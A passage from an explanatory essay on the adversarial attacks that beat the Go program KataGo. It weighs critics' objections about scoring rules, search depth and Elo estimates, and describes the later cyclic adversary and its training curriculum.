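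In the thread started by xutw21, Gleave, a co-author of the attack paper, conceded part of this objection. He wrote that it was reasonable to call the attack "a little contrived" and that the games might look artificial to Go players. He defended Tromp-Taylor rules as the standard way to evaluate Go programs, and said that the KataGo paper had used them for its own matches against two other programs, ELF and Leela Zero. The commenter picardythird found this misleading because Chinese and Japanese rules are far more common. That is true of games between people, but matches between programs need a scoring method that doesn't require the players to agree on which stones are dead.

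One author admitted on LessWrong that the team could have explained the rules better. Wang and colleagues responded to the criticism in the next version of the paper by adding an appendix on the rules, with a section on how people finish a game, and repeating their tests of the pass adversary with settings closer to those of real matches.

Games between a person and a bot are less clear-cut, because software has to handle the bot's side of the agreement. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a former moderator recalled a case from a couple of years earlier in which a cheat found a way to make a bot on the server pass too early and used it from several accounts. A second person began doing the same, and the bot's owner didn't answer messages for several days, so the moderator shut down all the related bots. They returned a few days later, after a fairly easy fix. The moderator kept the technical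 details private, so the trick may have had little in common with the attack on KataGo, but it worked on a server where every ruleset lets players remove dead stones.

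## The objection that KataGo was given too little search

KataGo makes the fatal early pass only when it searches very little, and several critics thought this mattered more than the scoring rules. They argued that even if KataGo had lost fairly, the researchers had beaten a weakened version that hardly anyone uses.

### A component tested on its own

The policy network is meant to suggest moves for the search to examine, and its ability to play well by itself is a by-product. In the Reddit thread started by xutw21, one critic accused the team of "breaking a component in isolation" and then drawing conclusions about very different systems. The critic compared the experiment to removing all of a system's failsafes, putting it in unfamiliar conditions and reporting that it failed. These comments are no longer in the thread, but Gleave quoted them in his replies.

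Writing as icosaplex in xutw21's thread, Wu said that KataGo's self-play was then using about 1,500 visits for each move it recorded for training, and that the number in competitions was typically in the high millions or tens of millions. He said Go networks have millions of parameters instead of billions partly because they must run fast enough for the search to use them a huge number of times.

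The largest search in the team's headline claim was 64 visits, less than a twentieth of the search used in KataGo's training and less than a hundred-thousandth of 10 million visits.

A little more search would also have taken almost no time. PC_Screen, another commenter in the thread started by xutw21, got 200 visits a second from a GTX 1650, a cheap graphics card for home computers. PC_Screen thought 100 visits would make KataGo immune, and that many take half a second on this card. At the same speed, 1,500 visits take 7.5 seconds and 10 million take almost 14 hours, so Wu's competition figures assume much faster hardware.

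### Why search stops the early pass

On KataGo's turns, as Wang and colleagues explain, its search uses the same formula as the adversary's and follows the move with the highest value of:

V(c) + α · p(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

V(c) is again the average estimate after a move, p(c) is the move's probability, and S is the number of positions examined, though KataGo counts every position in the tree. The second term, weighted by α, favours likely moves that the search has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns, the search subtracts this term and follows the move with the lowest total, because the opponent wants KataGo to lose.

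In a hypothetical position, KataGo is far ahead by human standards but behind on the strict count, and it can only pass or capture a stray stone. Its search reaches two passes and uses the actual result.

- The policy network gives the pass 80 per cent and the capture 20 per cent. It also gives the opponent an 80 per cent chance of passing in reply.
- The value network puts KataGo's chance of winning at 0.99 in every unfinished position.
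- If both players pass, KataGo has lost, which counts as 0.
- α is 1, an untried move starts with the average of the position before it, and the likelier move wins any tie.

The first few visits go like this:

1. The first visit covers only the current position. If the search stops here, the policy network chooses the move and KataGo passes.
2. The second visit adds the position after KataGo's pass, which the value network rates at 0.99.
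3. On the third visit, the pass scores 0.99 + 0.8 × 1/2 = 1.39 and the capture scores 0.99 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.19, so the search follows the pass again. The opponent's likeliest reply is also a pass. The game is over and lost, and the average for KataGo's pass drops from 0.99 to 0.495.
4. On the fourth visit, the pass scores 0.495 + 0.8 × 1.414/3 = 0.87. The capture starts from the average of the whole tree, now 0.66, and scores 0.66 + 0.2 × 1.414 = 0.94. The search tries it for the first time and gets an estimate of 0.99.

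Most later visits go to the capture. KataGo usually plays the move it has explored most, so its choice changes as the search grows:

| Visits | Positions examined after the pass | Positions examined after the capture | KataGo's usual choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | Pass |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | Pass |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | Capture |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | Capture |
| 16 | 4 | 11 | Capture |
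| 32 | 5 | 26 | Capture |

The search reaches the lost game on its third visit, but KataGo would still pass if the search stopped after three or four visits. The critic who had complained about testing a component pointed out in the thread started by xutw21 that this formula keeps giving visits to a move with a high probability even after the search has found that it loses, a known problem in very small searches. The critic believed that a newer method of choosing moves, developed for DeepMind's MuZero, would fix this with a single visit. If so, some of KataGo's losses at a handful of visits came from the formula as well as the network. Gleave said the team would look into testing other methods.

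The number of visits KataGo needs also depends on how its network predicts the opponent will reply. If the network gave the opponent's pass only 1 per cent and another reply 99 per cent, the search would examine about 99 positions after the other reply before it tried the pass. It would need about 125 visits in all to find the lost game, and more before it favoured the capture over KataGo's own pass. An opponent that can steer KataGo into such positions could therefore beat a somewhat larger search.

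### Why the network may not learn what the search finds

One of the paper's authors had argued that KataGo's policy network should also avoid the early pass, because it is trained to imitate the search, which avoids it. In the thread started by xutw21, ummicantthinkof1 explained how this training could fail. During training, the search might explore scattering stray stones across the opponent's area, find the right reply and reject those moves. Neither side would then play them in the game. KataGo trains only on positions that arise in its games, so the reply would never become a training example.

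A program trained without search would encounter the trick in real games and have to learn to counter it. ummicantthinkof1 therefore thought the simplest explanation was that the team had used the policy network in a setting it had not been trained for.

Gleave argued that if training passes on what the search finds, the latest network without search should play about as well as an earlier network with it. The critic replied that falling short of this would only show that the network needed more training, and that a better experiment would show that self-play with search kept producing data that failed to correct the flaw. Gleave answered in xutw21's thread that the adversary had trained for only about 0.5 per cent as long as KataGo. He doubted that 0.5 per cent more self-play would fix the problem, because he thought self-play had stopped exploring beyond a narrow range of positions.

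The scripted attacks give the critic some support. With KataGo's search turned off, Edge won every game against the early network that began the adversary's curriculum, but fewer than half its games as White against the latest network. KataGo had evidently learned something about early passes from further self-play, but not enough to stop an opponent trained specifically to cause them.

### The first results against search

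In the November 2022 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues tested KataGo with small searches as well as its policy network alone. With KataGo at 32 visits, the pass adversary won 80 per cent of games using the sampling version of its own search and more than 99 per cent using the recursive version. At 64 visits, it won 54 per cent, but only by using 4,096 visits per move itself. At 128 visits, it won less than 10 per cent.

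The abstract that xutw21 posted described this as a win rate above 50 per cent "when KataGo uses enough search to be near-superhuman". That claim rests on the games at 64 visits and on an estimate of KataGo's strength at that setting, since no human professionals had played against it at 64 visits.

### How strong is KataGo at 64 visits?

The team estimated KataGo's strength in Elo points. On this scale, a lead of 400 points means that the stronger player should win about ten games for each one it loses. Wang and colleagues linked KataGo to human professionals through another open-source program, ELF OpenGo. Their January 2023 version gives the steps:

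1. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals while making 80,000 visits per move. The team assumed it would win at least 90 per cent of games against the best human, who had a rating of 3845. That puts ELF OpenGo about 400 points higher, at 4245 or more.
2. The strongest network in the 2019 KataGo paper was slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo when both made 1,600 visits. The team therefore gave it the same 4245 at 80,000 visits.
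3. By the team's extrapolation, cutting that network's search from 80,000 visits to 1,600 costs it about 834 points.
4. The KataGo network that the adversary attacked won 27 of 3,200 games without search against the older network with 1,600 visits. That makes it about 823 points weaker.

Subtracting both gaps from 4245 leaves 2588 for the attacked network without search, the level of a weak professional. In the first version of the paper, the estimates were about 2500 without search and about 3563 with 64 visits. At that "near-superhuman" level, KataGo would still be 282 points below the best human player and should lose about five games out of six to them.

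Each step in these estimates adds some uncertainty. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that 20 straight wins are statistically compatible with a true win rate as low as 83 per cent. They later noticed that the version of ELF OpenGo that beat the professionals was a prototype, about 150 points weaker than the final model. Correcting this raised their estimates for KataGo by 150 points, to 2738 without search.

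They also found that 8 visits add about 325 points and 512 visits add about 1,762. Strength rises by roughly the same amount with each doubling of search, and 64 is three doublings from both 8 and 512, so a reasonable estimate for 64 visits is halfway between those gains, or about 1,044 points. On the corrected scale, this would give KataGo at 64 visits a rating of about 3780, close to that of the best human. The authors' label fairly described this estimate.

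Wu objected in xutw21's thread to what the rating implied. He wrote that KataGo might be near-superhuman at 64 visits in familiar positions, but that the adversary's positions were nothing like those. If 64 visits were barely enough for superhuman play in ordinary games, he argued, KataGo should need more in even slightly unfamiliar positions. He saw this as part of a wider pattern in Go programs.

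The attack supports his objection. The rating chain works only if a player who beats a strong opponent should also beat weaker ones. The pass adversary loses to novices but beats KataGo when KataGo plays without search, so no single rating describes its strength. We can use a rating of 3563 to predict how KataGo should do against ordinary opponents, but it is little help in estimating how much search KataGo needs against this one.

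### Wu's attempt to reproduce the early pass

Wu also tried to reproduce the result, and a LessWrong commenter relayed his findings from a Discord server used by computer Go developers. Wu ran KataGo on positions from the published games in which it had passed. The policy network alone was vulnerable, and the adversary's positions tended to raise the probability it gave to passing. But Wu could not get KataGo to pass when it used even a tiny amount of search.

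The commenter suggested three explanations for the difference. KataGo's behaviour might have changed since the version the team used. The team's changes to the program might have broken something. Or there might be a bug in KataGo's own code for playing matches between networks, which the team had used for most of its games. The commenter had the impression that Wu considered the last explanation quite plausible.

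Wu's test was narrower than a new set of games because it used only positions from games already played, whereas a live adversary can change its plan when KataGo refuses to pass. It still raised a serious problem for the claims about search. If KataGo with a small search would not pass in positions where the game records showed it passing, something other than the positions had to explain the difference.

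### The revised figures

When Wang and colleagues repeated their tests for the January 2023 version of their paper, the pass adversary did much worse against search. At 8 visits, it won 15 per cent of games with sampling and 88 per cent with the recursive version. At 16 visits, the recursive version won 8 per cent. The adversary could not exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more, where the first version of the paper had reported win rates of 80 and over 99 per cent.

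| KataGo's visits | November 2022 | January 2023 |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99% | 100% with sampling |
| 8 | Not among the main reported results | 15% with sampling, 88% with recursive search |
| 16 | Not among the main reported results | 8% with recursive search |
| 32 | 80% with sampling, over 99% with recursive search | Unable to exploit KataGo |
| 64 | 54% with 4,096 adversary visits | Unable to exploit KataGo |
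| 128 | Under 10% | Unable to exploit KataGo |

The figures for sampling at 1 and 8 visits come from games in which the adversary made 200 visits per move. Giving the adversary more visits did not help against KataGo at 8 visits. The simple scripts stopped working well at even fewer KataGo visits, with none doing well once KataGo made at least 4.

In their list of changes, Wang and colleagues say only that they repeated the tests "with configurations more similar to those used in actual match-play". They do not name the settings there or say how far the win rates fell. This is consistent with Wu's failure to reproduce the early pass, but it does not show whether a bug, a deliberate setting or something else caused the original results.

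KataGo's temperature setting can greatly change how often it makes a fatal pass, though there is no evidence that this setting caused the losses. Wang and colleagues explain that KataGo picks a move c with probability proportional to S(c)^(1/τ), where S(c) is the number of positions searched after that move and τ is the temperature. In the toy example at 32 visits, KataGo searched 5 positions after the pass and 26 after the capture. With τ at 1, it would pass 5 times in 31, or 16 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one fatal pass over 20 similar turns would be 97 per cent. With τ at 0.2, it would pass about once in 3,800 turns, and the chance over 20 turns would be about half a per cent. Go programs usually play more randomly in self-play than in matches, so testing KataGo with its self-play settings could make a small search look much less safe than it is.

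The win rates in the abstracts of the early workshop versions also differed, with one giving over 50 per cent against near-superhuman KataGo and another over 80 per cent. These figures resemble the first results at 64 and 32 visits, so the authors may have chosen different settings to report. The list of changes does not mention the discrepancy, and no published explanation has turned up.

The revision greatly weakened the claim about strength. At 8 visits, the highest setting at which the adversary still won most of its games, Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's rating at 2913, within the world's top 750 players. They later corrected this to 3063, within the top 500. By this estimate, KataGo at 8 visits is as strong as a good professional but far from superhuman. The critics were therefore right that the pass adversary had not beaten KataGo at anywhere near its full strength.

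### Did search remove the flaw or hide it?

In the thread started by xutw21, Gleave agreed that search looked like a promising defence, but he was not sure why it worked. It might make KataGo robust, or it might only make KataGo's mistakes harder for the adversary to find. He compared the second possibility to gradient masking, a problem in research on image classifiers. Some defences hide the mathematical signal that an attacker uses to find errors without removing the errors, so a better attack still succeeds.

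There was good reason to suspect that the adversary won because KataGo was given too little search. The sampling version of the attack underestimates KataGo when KataGo searches, so the adversary may lose simply because it mispredicts KataGo's replies.

In the January 2023 figures, better prediction of KataGo's moves raised the adversary's win rate at 8 visits from 15 to 88 per cent, so most of the apparent protection from search at that level came from the adversary's poor model of its opponent. At 16 visits, the adversary won only 8 per cent of games even with the better model, so the larger search seems to have protected KataGo from this adversary's trick. Gleave had guessed that KataGo would need closer to 1,600 visits than 100 to solve the problem, which now looks far too high for this adversary.

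The test could have been harder, because the pass adversary had trained only against KataGo without search. Its network had no chance to learn which positions would mislead KataGo when it searched. An adversary trained against search from the start might have done better.

Separate work by Finbarr Timbers and others, which Wang and colleagues describe, gave the team reason to try. Timbers's group trained a similar attacker against a private copy of AlphaZero and gradually increased its search during training. The attacker won 90 per cent of games against AlphaZero without search and 65 per cent when it made 800 visits. Nobody had tested that copy against KataGo or a human, but Wang and colleagues estimated its strength at between the top 300 human players and slightly superhuman. If this estimate is roughly right, 800 visits do not generally protect a strong Go program against an opponent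 trained to beat it.

A different attack from the same period worked only against much weaker search. Li-Cheng Lan and others made KataGo play badly by adding two carefully chosen moves to a position, but Wang and colleagues report that this worked when KataGo used fewer than 50 visits. They also considered the altered positions unrealistic, because the move history implied that KataGo had played a poor move on its previous turn.

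In the thread started by xutw21, Gleave mainly argued that search still depends on KataGo's networks. KataGo usually can't search to the end of a game, so it has to rely on the value network's estimates of the last positions it reaches. If those estimates are badly wrong in the same direction, a larger search may only partly correct the errors. He accepted that an unlimited search would eventually find the right move, but nobody could say in advance how much search would be enough.

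The early pass is unusually easy for search to correct, because KataGo needs to look only two moves ahead, at its own pass and the reply, to reach a finished game with an exact result. A mistake that is punished 30 moves later is harder for search to find. Search can therefore prevent the early pass without protecting KataGo from other attacks, and the results against the pass adversary don't show whether it also protects against those.

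### Systems that cannot search

Besides the KGS bots and AlphaStar, Gleave also cited OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, to defend tests without search. He said that adding search to it or to AlphaStar was still a research problem. The critic replied in xutw21's thread that such programs were a poor comparison, because their networks make all the decisions and should therefore be more robust than a network designed to be used with search. Gleave wasn't convinced and said that, as he remembered it, some human players had found ways to exploit OpenAI Five.

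He added that search is less useful in games with many more possible moves than Go, and that in many real situations a program cannot predict the consequences of an action well enough to search. Wu took nearly the opposite view in the same thread started by xutw21. He suspected that no general solution would work without something like search, meaning any extra computation that checks a first impression. People misread optical illusions at a glance and correct themselves after a second or two of thought, and they react badly to a completely new situation when they must decide instantly. Wu thought it unreasonable to expect a network to do better. He also pointed out that people somehow manage to think ahead even when they have countless options and cannot fully predict what will happen.

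The two men partly agreed, since Wu's argument implies that a network playing without search will fail in strange positions, which is close to what the team had set out to show. They differed over what the failure meant for KataGo. According to the LessWrong commenter who relayed Wu's tests, the attack didn't trouble Wu because it arose only in artificial situations and because search was a perfectly good way to fix it.

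The same commenter thought that fixing the policy network could make KataGo worse, because the network would have to use some of its limited capacity to recognise these odd positions, or become so cautious about passing that it annoyed its human opponents. Either effect is plausible, but nobody in the discussion measured them. A few extra visits are an easier fix for a program that always searches.

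### What would count as enough search?

Gleave eventually conceded part of the critic's case, calling the objection "a fair criticism" in the thread started by xutw21. He restated it as a distinction between systems whose policy has to work alone and systems in which the policy is only one component. The team had tested KataGo as if it were the first kind. He still thought the results showed that a network strong enough to beat many people could have subtle weaknesses, similar to those earlier work had found in less capable systems. But he accepted that the attack's fading at 128 visits weakened the team's evidence, and he said they wanted to exploit a KataGo that searched more.

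He then asked the critic whether beating KataGo at 600 visits, which he took to be the upper end of what it used in self-play, would be convincing, or whether the attack would have to work at 10,000 to 100,000 visits.

Wu replied by correcting the lower figure to 1,500 visits. Beating KataGo at that level would answer the complaint that the team had given it less search than it had in training. Serious competition uses far more search, and even 100,000 visits would be a small fraction of the usual amount. Wu wrote in xutw21's thread that he "would not be so surprised" if the team could scale the attack up to 1,500 visits, and that it would be interesting to see. The pass adversary never came close to winning at that level, but the cyclic adversary later won at search levels well beyond the highest figure Gleave had suggested.

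## The objection that the failure was real but unsurprising

Other critics accepted that KataGo had made a genuine mistake but disputed its significance. Some thought that specialists already knew about failures of this kind. Others considered it a minor bug, or argued that passing early was better behaviour than playing on.

### Superhuman only in familiar positions

In the Reddit thread started by xutw21, Wu said he thought the research was good on the whole. His objection to the label "near-superhuman" rested on a broader claim that AlphaZero-style training makes a program superhuman only in positions that resemble those in its self-play, and that these may leave out important parts of a game as large as Go. He thought that none of the usual ways of adding randomness to self-play covered the rest well enough.

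His main example was Mi Yuting's flying dagger, a joseki, which is an opening sequence that players study in advance because it should give both sides a fair result. Wu explained that the best play in this one leads to many rare shapes and unusual moves and involves an unusually large number of choices. He suggested in *Flying dagger tesujis*, written under the name lightvector, that it might be even more complex than the taisha and the avalanche, two notoriously difficult openings.

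Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two programs that reproduced AlphaZero's methods, misjudged many variations of the flying dagger. Wu attributed the errors to self-play that had explored too few of these variations. An experienced player who had learned the right ones could exploit the errors.

Self-play can miss such a variation. Suppose it depends on six unusual moves in a row, and self-play chooses each of them one time in 20. Self-play would then complete the variation about once in 64 million attempts, and KataGo's whole training consisted of about 57 million games. The odds in this example are invented, but a program that gives the key moves a low probability will rarely play the games that could correct it.

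Wu said KataGo could handle the flying dagger only because its developers had added training on variations people had picked. KataGo's release note *Experimental Neural Nets* describes networks trained this way. Between 5 and 10 per cent of their training used positions from people and other outside sources. KataGo started self-play games from these positions, and in some of them its search had to look more deeply at a suggested move that might be unexpectedly good. KataGo still played the games itself, so it could find out whether the suggestion worked.

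*Updates and a New Run*, a post on the trading firm Jane Street's technical blog, describes a similar method for teaching KataGo a single hard Go problem. The developers started games from positions in people's attempted solutions without telling KataGo which moves people considered best. They had been unsure whether a bot could learn the problem, because modern bots were known to struggle with large fights and unusual shapes.

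Wu also saw failures in ordinary professional games. He roughly estimated that once every couple of games, KataGo or another bot missed a major tactic that the human players had judged correctly, even when the bot searched tens of thousands of positions. He hypothesized that people sometimes reach positions that self-play never would, for example when both sides make mistakes that cancel out. Some of these tactics may also be hard for bots for other reasons.

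His examples support the researchers' finding. Wang and colleagues had also guessed that KataGo misjudged the adversary's games because they were unlike its self-play. The flying dagger shows that a similar failure can occur without strange boards or a computer scoring rule. But his examples also support his objection to the label "near-superhuman".

Wu's account has its own weakness, because almost every Go game soon reaches a position that KataGo has never seen, and KataGo usually plays well there. Calling a position unfamiliar therefore explains little unless we can tell in advance which new positions are different enough to cause trouble, and Wu did not offer a test for this. He did say that people who followed computer Go already knew about such failures, while academic researchers apparently did not.

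### A known weakness of self-play

On Twitter, one critic called the failure of naive self-play to produce unexploitable players "textbook level material" and cited the textbook *Multiagent Systems*. The critic came from that field, which studies how several decision-makers behave when each one's best choice depends on the others. The critic added that researchers had studied less exploitable methods for decades, and hoped future work would address new problems instead of rediscovering known facts.

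We can put a number on the weakness the critic had in mind. A player's exploitability is the gap between the best result any opponent can get against that player and the result under perfect play:

exploitability(π) = max u(b, π) − v

Here π is the player's strategy, u(b, π) is the average result for an opponent using strategy b, and v is the opponent's result when both sides play perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, v is 0. If a player chooses rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper averages 1/2 − 1/4, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. Exploitability is 1 for a player who always chooses rock and 0 for one who mixes all three equally.

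Naive self-play can cycle from rock to paper to scissors, and each version has an exploitability of 1. The average of those three versions is the equal mix, which no opponent can exploit. More training of the same kind would never find that mix, because the program keeps only its latest version.

Nobody can calculate the best possible opponent in Go, but any adversary's win rate sets a minimum for exploitability. If two perfect players swapped colours evenly, each would win half their games, so exploitability can be at most 50 percentage points. The pass adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo without search, which would make that version's exploitability at least 49.9 points.

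One author replied that a scholar in this field had good reason to be unsurprised, but that most machine-learning experts the team consulted beforehand had expected the attack to fail. The author hoped the result would interest those experts in the older research. The author also argued that the limits of self-play needed to be common knowledge, because the method was still widely used and had produced famous successes such as AlphaZero and OpenAI Five.

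The author did not say how many experts the team had asked, so this is weak evidence about what the field believed. A better defence is that the theory shows only that naive self-play comes with no guarantee, not how large the weakness will be in a particular program or how much computation it will take to find. Wang and colleagues accepted that KataGo must have weak spots, since perfect play is out of reach, but expected self-play to have removed the easy ones. A theorist could have predicted some exploitability without predicting that a tiny fraction of KataGo's training compute would be enough to reveal almost the maximum exploitability.

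A LessWrong commenter similarly thought that the general point was old but that the ease of the attack was new and interesting. The commenter wanted the paper to discuss earlier work better, and worried that AI alignment researchers, who often work apart from other fields, were prone to rediscovering known results. The paper's first version did cite some earlier work, including Brown's on fictitious play and the attack on AlphaZero by Timbers's group.

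Training methods that produce less exploitable players needed much more computation or time. In the thread started by xutw21, Gleave described training KataGo against the adversary, then training a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and so on. He compared this to policy-space response oracles, a method in which each new player learns to beat a mixture of earlier ones. The team was considering it, but he said it would take far more computation than ordinary self-play. The first version of the attack paper also mentioned training against a varied population of opponents, which had made players harder to exploit in earlier work but took much longer.

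### A paper about a bug?

The Reddit commenter picardythird compared the work to "a full research paper about a bug report". On this view, any complicated program will misbehave in some extremely rare situation, and developers of game-playing programs patch such problems all the time. In the thread started by xutw21, DontTakeAnyCrap recalled a bot called SpringBot that played so few openings that people could beat it repeatedly with the same trick. Its developers added more openings, but the trick still worked whenever the bot played the old opening.

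Wang and colleagues' own experiments support the claim that the early pass was easy to patch. They stopped the pass adversary with a rule that lets KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves are inside its own pass-alive territory.

The patch had a drawback for human opponents, because it made KataGo keep playing long after the result was clear. The average game against the adversary grew from 95 moves to 421, about twice the length of a typical professional game. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly. The defended version won 456 of 1,000 games against the ordinary version when neither searched, and 461 of 1,000 when both made 2,048 visits. That is a loss of about 30 Elo points, probably too large to be chance but small enough for the authors to call the two versions about equally strong. They later found that the patch had also introduced a new vulnerability.

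Retraining the network would be a different kind of repair. The LessWrong commenter who worried that it would make KataGo weaker or more annoying compared the problem to driving on a road strewn with fairly realistic models of children, where about one figure in a thousand is a real child. A tired driver, relying on instinct, will learn to ignore the figures and eventually hit a child, while an alert driver will notice that some of them are alive and start checking.

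Driving schools could prepare people for this road by putting model children in lessons and tests. The commenter thought this would work but would not be worth it, because drivers might become worse at noticing common dangers or drive too slowly everywhere. The commenter saw the same trade-off in retraining KataGo and did not object to a network whose initial evaluations sometimes needed checking.

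The analogy is a good argument against retraining KataGo for ordinary use, where hardly anyone would set such a trap. It is a weaker argument that the flaw is unimportant, because it assumes the strange road comes up by chance. An opponent who wants to win can create the dangerous situation in nearly every game, as the pass adversary did, even if it is rare in normal play.

Patches also depend on someone knowing what to fix. Wang and colleagues, drawing largely on discussions with Wu, list other weaknesses that Go programs have had. One involves the ladder, a chase in which the defender has only one way to keep escaping and the attacker has only one way to keep threatening capture. The pattern repeats diagonally across the board, often for dozens of moves, and the outcome depends on which stones it meets at the far end. Beginners learn ladders early, but bots can misjudge them even when searching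 thousands of positions per move.

KataGo's developers solved the ladder problem by calculating ladders separately and giving the result to the network as an input. They also gave the network a count of each group's liberties, because bots sometimes failed to detect that a very large group was about to be captured. These repairs support picardythird's point that developers can patch known flaws, but they would not have helped with the early pass before somebody found it.

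Gleave wanted to know why self-play had not found and fixed the problem. In the thread started by xutw21, he argued that if self-play could miss this weakness, it might miss subtler ones. No one could tell from a single bug how many others there were, but the team had at least found this one by training a program, without knowing in advance what to look for.

### Was passing the better behaviour?

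One LessWrong commenter thought KataGo deserved congratulations for passing, even though this lost the game under the computer rules. The commenter argued that its developers had built it mainly for people, who would find it tiresome to capture stones that were obviously dead, so KataGo had done what people wanted. The commenter saw this as a success at a central task of AI alignment, getting a program to serve human aims instead of maximizing a formal score that only roughly measures them.

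If consideration explained the early pass, KataGo should also pass when it searches more. But *Pass attack* reports that even a small amount of search stops the attack, so the pass looks like a failure to foresee the result. A supporter of the commenter who praised KataGo could reply that search makes it less considerate, but then the praise would apply only to a version that few people use. The commenter later added a note saying that the situation was less clear-cut than it had first appeared.

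The person who made the driver analogy liked a milder version of the argument, that KataGo, whatever the cause, had learned a habit that suited human players but made it easier to exploit. This argument is fair for games in which people remove dead stones before counting. But someone who sets KataGo to play under strict area scoring has chosen a different game, in which the same habit can turn a win into a loss.

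### Would training give broad protection?

In the thread started by xutw21, Wu asked whether the early pass was like the mistakes of image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Training on altered pictures helps against those changes but often leaves the classifier vulnerable to slightly different ones. Alternatively, KataGo might have had too little practice with positions like the adversary's, in which case more training could solve the problem.

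Wu proposed an experiment to find out. The developers would train KataGo's network on these positions until it learned both to avoid passing and to predict that the opponent would pass in reply. The second lesson would help the search, which may need many visits to discover that passing loses if the network assigns that reply a low probability. They would then freeze the network and see whether a slightly updated adversary could beat it. Wu thought the result would be at least as informative as an attack on KataGo with more search.

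Earlier evidence on whether retraining would help was mixed. Extra training had helped KataGo with the flying dagger opening, but an adversary, unlike an opening, can adapt to the retraining. When Gleave and others retrained their simulated robots in 2020, a new adversary beat both the retrained robots and the originals. Wang and colleagues thought retraining might work better for a professional-level program, which should have fewer distinct ways to fail.

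A poster in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* later argued that because each known attack on Go programs involved a clear concept, such as passing too early, a program might learn these concepts one by one until no obvious weakness remained. The poster thought its network would need only a rough grasp of each, because search could correct the remaining errors. When KataGo's developers retrained it against the cyclic attack, the new networks beat the original adversary, but according to FAR AI's *Early adversarial training*, the adversary beat them too after further training. Wu asked whether KataGo would learn the general danger of passing early or only force its opponent to find a slightly different trap.

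## The cyclic attack and the two original objections

Wu had suggested retraining KataGo to avoid the early pass and then checking whether an updated adversary could still beat it. The team ran a similar test without retraining KataGo. They added a rule that stops it from passing too early and trained a new adversary against the modified program. Soon after the first version of the paper appeared, a co-author had written on LessWrong that the team was already looking for attacks that did not depend on a technicality in the rules.

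The January 2023 version of *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* describes the new program, the cyclic adversary. It wins by capturing a large group of KataGo's stones, and it won most of its test games even when KataGo made ten million visits per move.

### A rule against passing early

FAR AI, the research organisation to which several of the authors belong, explains on its project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, why the team wanted the rule. Once an adversary finds the early pass, further training is unlikely to produce a different strategy, because the trick already wins nearly every game against KataGo playing without search. If the rule blocked that trick, training could succeed only by finding another weakness.

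The rule takes effect after KataGo has finished its search and before it chooses a move:

1. KataGo searches as usual.
2. The program sets the probability of passing to zero, unless KataGo has no legal moves or all of its legal moves are inside its own pass-alive territory.
3. The program also rules out every move inside KataGo's own pass-alive territory.
4. KataGo chooses from the moves that remain.

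Suppose the search assigns a 70 per cent probability to passing, 20 per cent to capturing a stray stone and 10 per cent to some other move. If passing is ruled out, KataGo captures the stone two times in three and plays the other move one time in three.

The third step keeps the rule from weakening KataGo's play. Late in a game, passing may be the only move KataGo rates highly. If the program removed only the pass, KataGo would have to choose among moves it rates poorly, including moves that fill its own eyes and endanger safe groups.

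This defence stopped the pass adversary, which lost all 1,600 games in the first version's test and all 1,000 in a second test reported in January. Of the simple scripts, Wang and colleagues found that only Mirror, which copies its opponent's moves across the diagonal, ever beat the defended version of the latest network, and it did so very rarely. The older network that had lost every game to random stones also lost only to Mirror once it had the defence.

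The defence made games much longer but weakened KataGo by only about 30 Elo points, so an adversary that beats the defended version is beating a program nearly as strong as the original.

A ban on passing can still force a bad move. In a position called a seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whichever player fills one lets the other capture, so neither should play there. These liberties are not inside anyone's pass-alive territory, so defended KataGo would have to fill one if it ran out of other moves. An adversary trained against this version might learn to exploit the ban instead of a weakness in KataGo's network. To check for this, the team also tested the new adversary against KataGo without the defence.

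### Training against a stronger and stronger KataGo

The cyclic adversary learned in the same way as the pass adversary, from games against a frozen KataGo, but it faced a much longer series of opponents. All of them had the defence. The January version lists them in order:

- Three early KataGo networks with 6 blocks of layers, as many as the adversary's own network, played without search.
- One network each with 10, 15 and 20 blocks followed, also without search.
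- Five 40-block networks came next, ending with the latest one, still without search.
- The latest network then played with 2 visits, 4 visits and so on, doubling up to 256.

The pass adversary had started against the 20-block network, which was the cyclic adversary's sixth opponent. Starting against weaker opponents makes sense, since the defence had removed the easy wins that an untrained adversary could get against the 20-block network. The cyclic adversary moved to the next opponent once it won more than half its games, but from the latest network onwards it had to win more than 75 per cent.

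The pass adversary never trained against search, and the cyclic adversary did but only up to 256 visits. The later tests at 2,048 visits gave KataGo eight times that much search, and the largest test gave it about 39,000 times that much.

The adversary's progress against those larger searches was uneven. After about 250 million training steps, its average winning and losing margins had mostly levelled off, but its losing margin against defended KataGo at 2,048 visits was slowly shrinking, and its win rate there eventually rose sharply. Someone who stopped training earlier could have concluded that 2,048 visits made KataGo safe.

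Training the cyclic adversary took far more computing than training the first one. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, puts it at 8 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The published paper gives 15,881 V100 days for KataGo's training, so 8 per cent would be about 1,270 days on one chip, compared with 20 for the pass adversary. CHAI may have used a different total for KataGo.

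### How the adversary captures the ring

The team's Go expert analysed a typical win in which the adversary played White and defended KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move.

In moves 1 to 9, the adversary plays odd and inferior moves. Before move 10, KataGo's estimated chance of winning is over 90 per cent. A strong human would also have a large advantage from this position.

At move 20, the adversary starts a sequence that leaves it with a small, compact group in one quarter of the board. By ordinary standards this group is dead. Elsewhere the adversary mostly plays on the second and third lines from the edge and lets KataGo take the centre. The expert suspected that this later helps the adversary, because KataGo rates its position in the centre as strong and ignores many of the moves played there.

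At move 74, the adversary begins to use its "dead" stones to surround part of KataGo's position. Over more than 100 moves, it closes in on KataGo's stones in the upper left, which form a loop disconnected from KataGo's other stones. Go players rarely produce such a loop in normal games, but the adversary produced one consistently.

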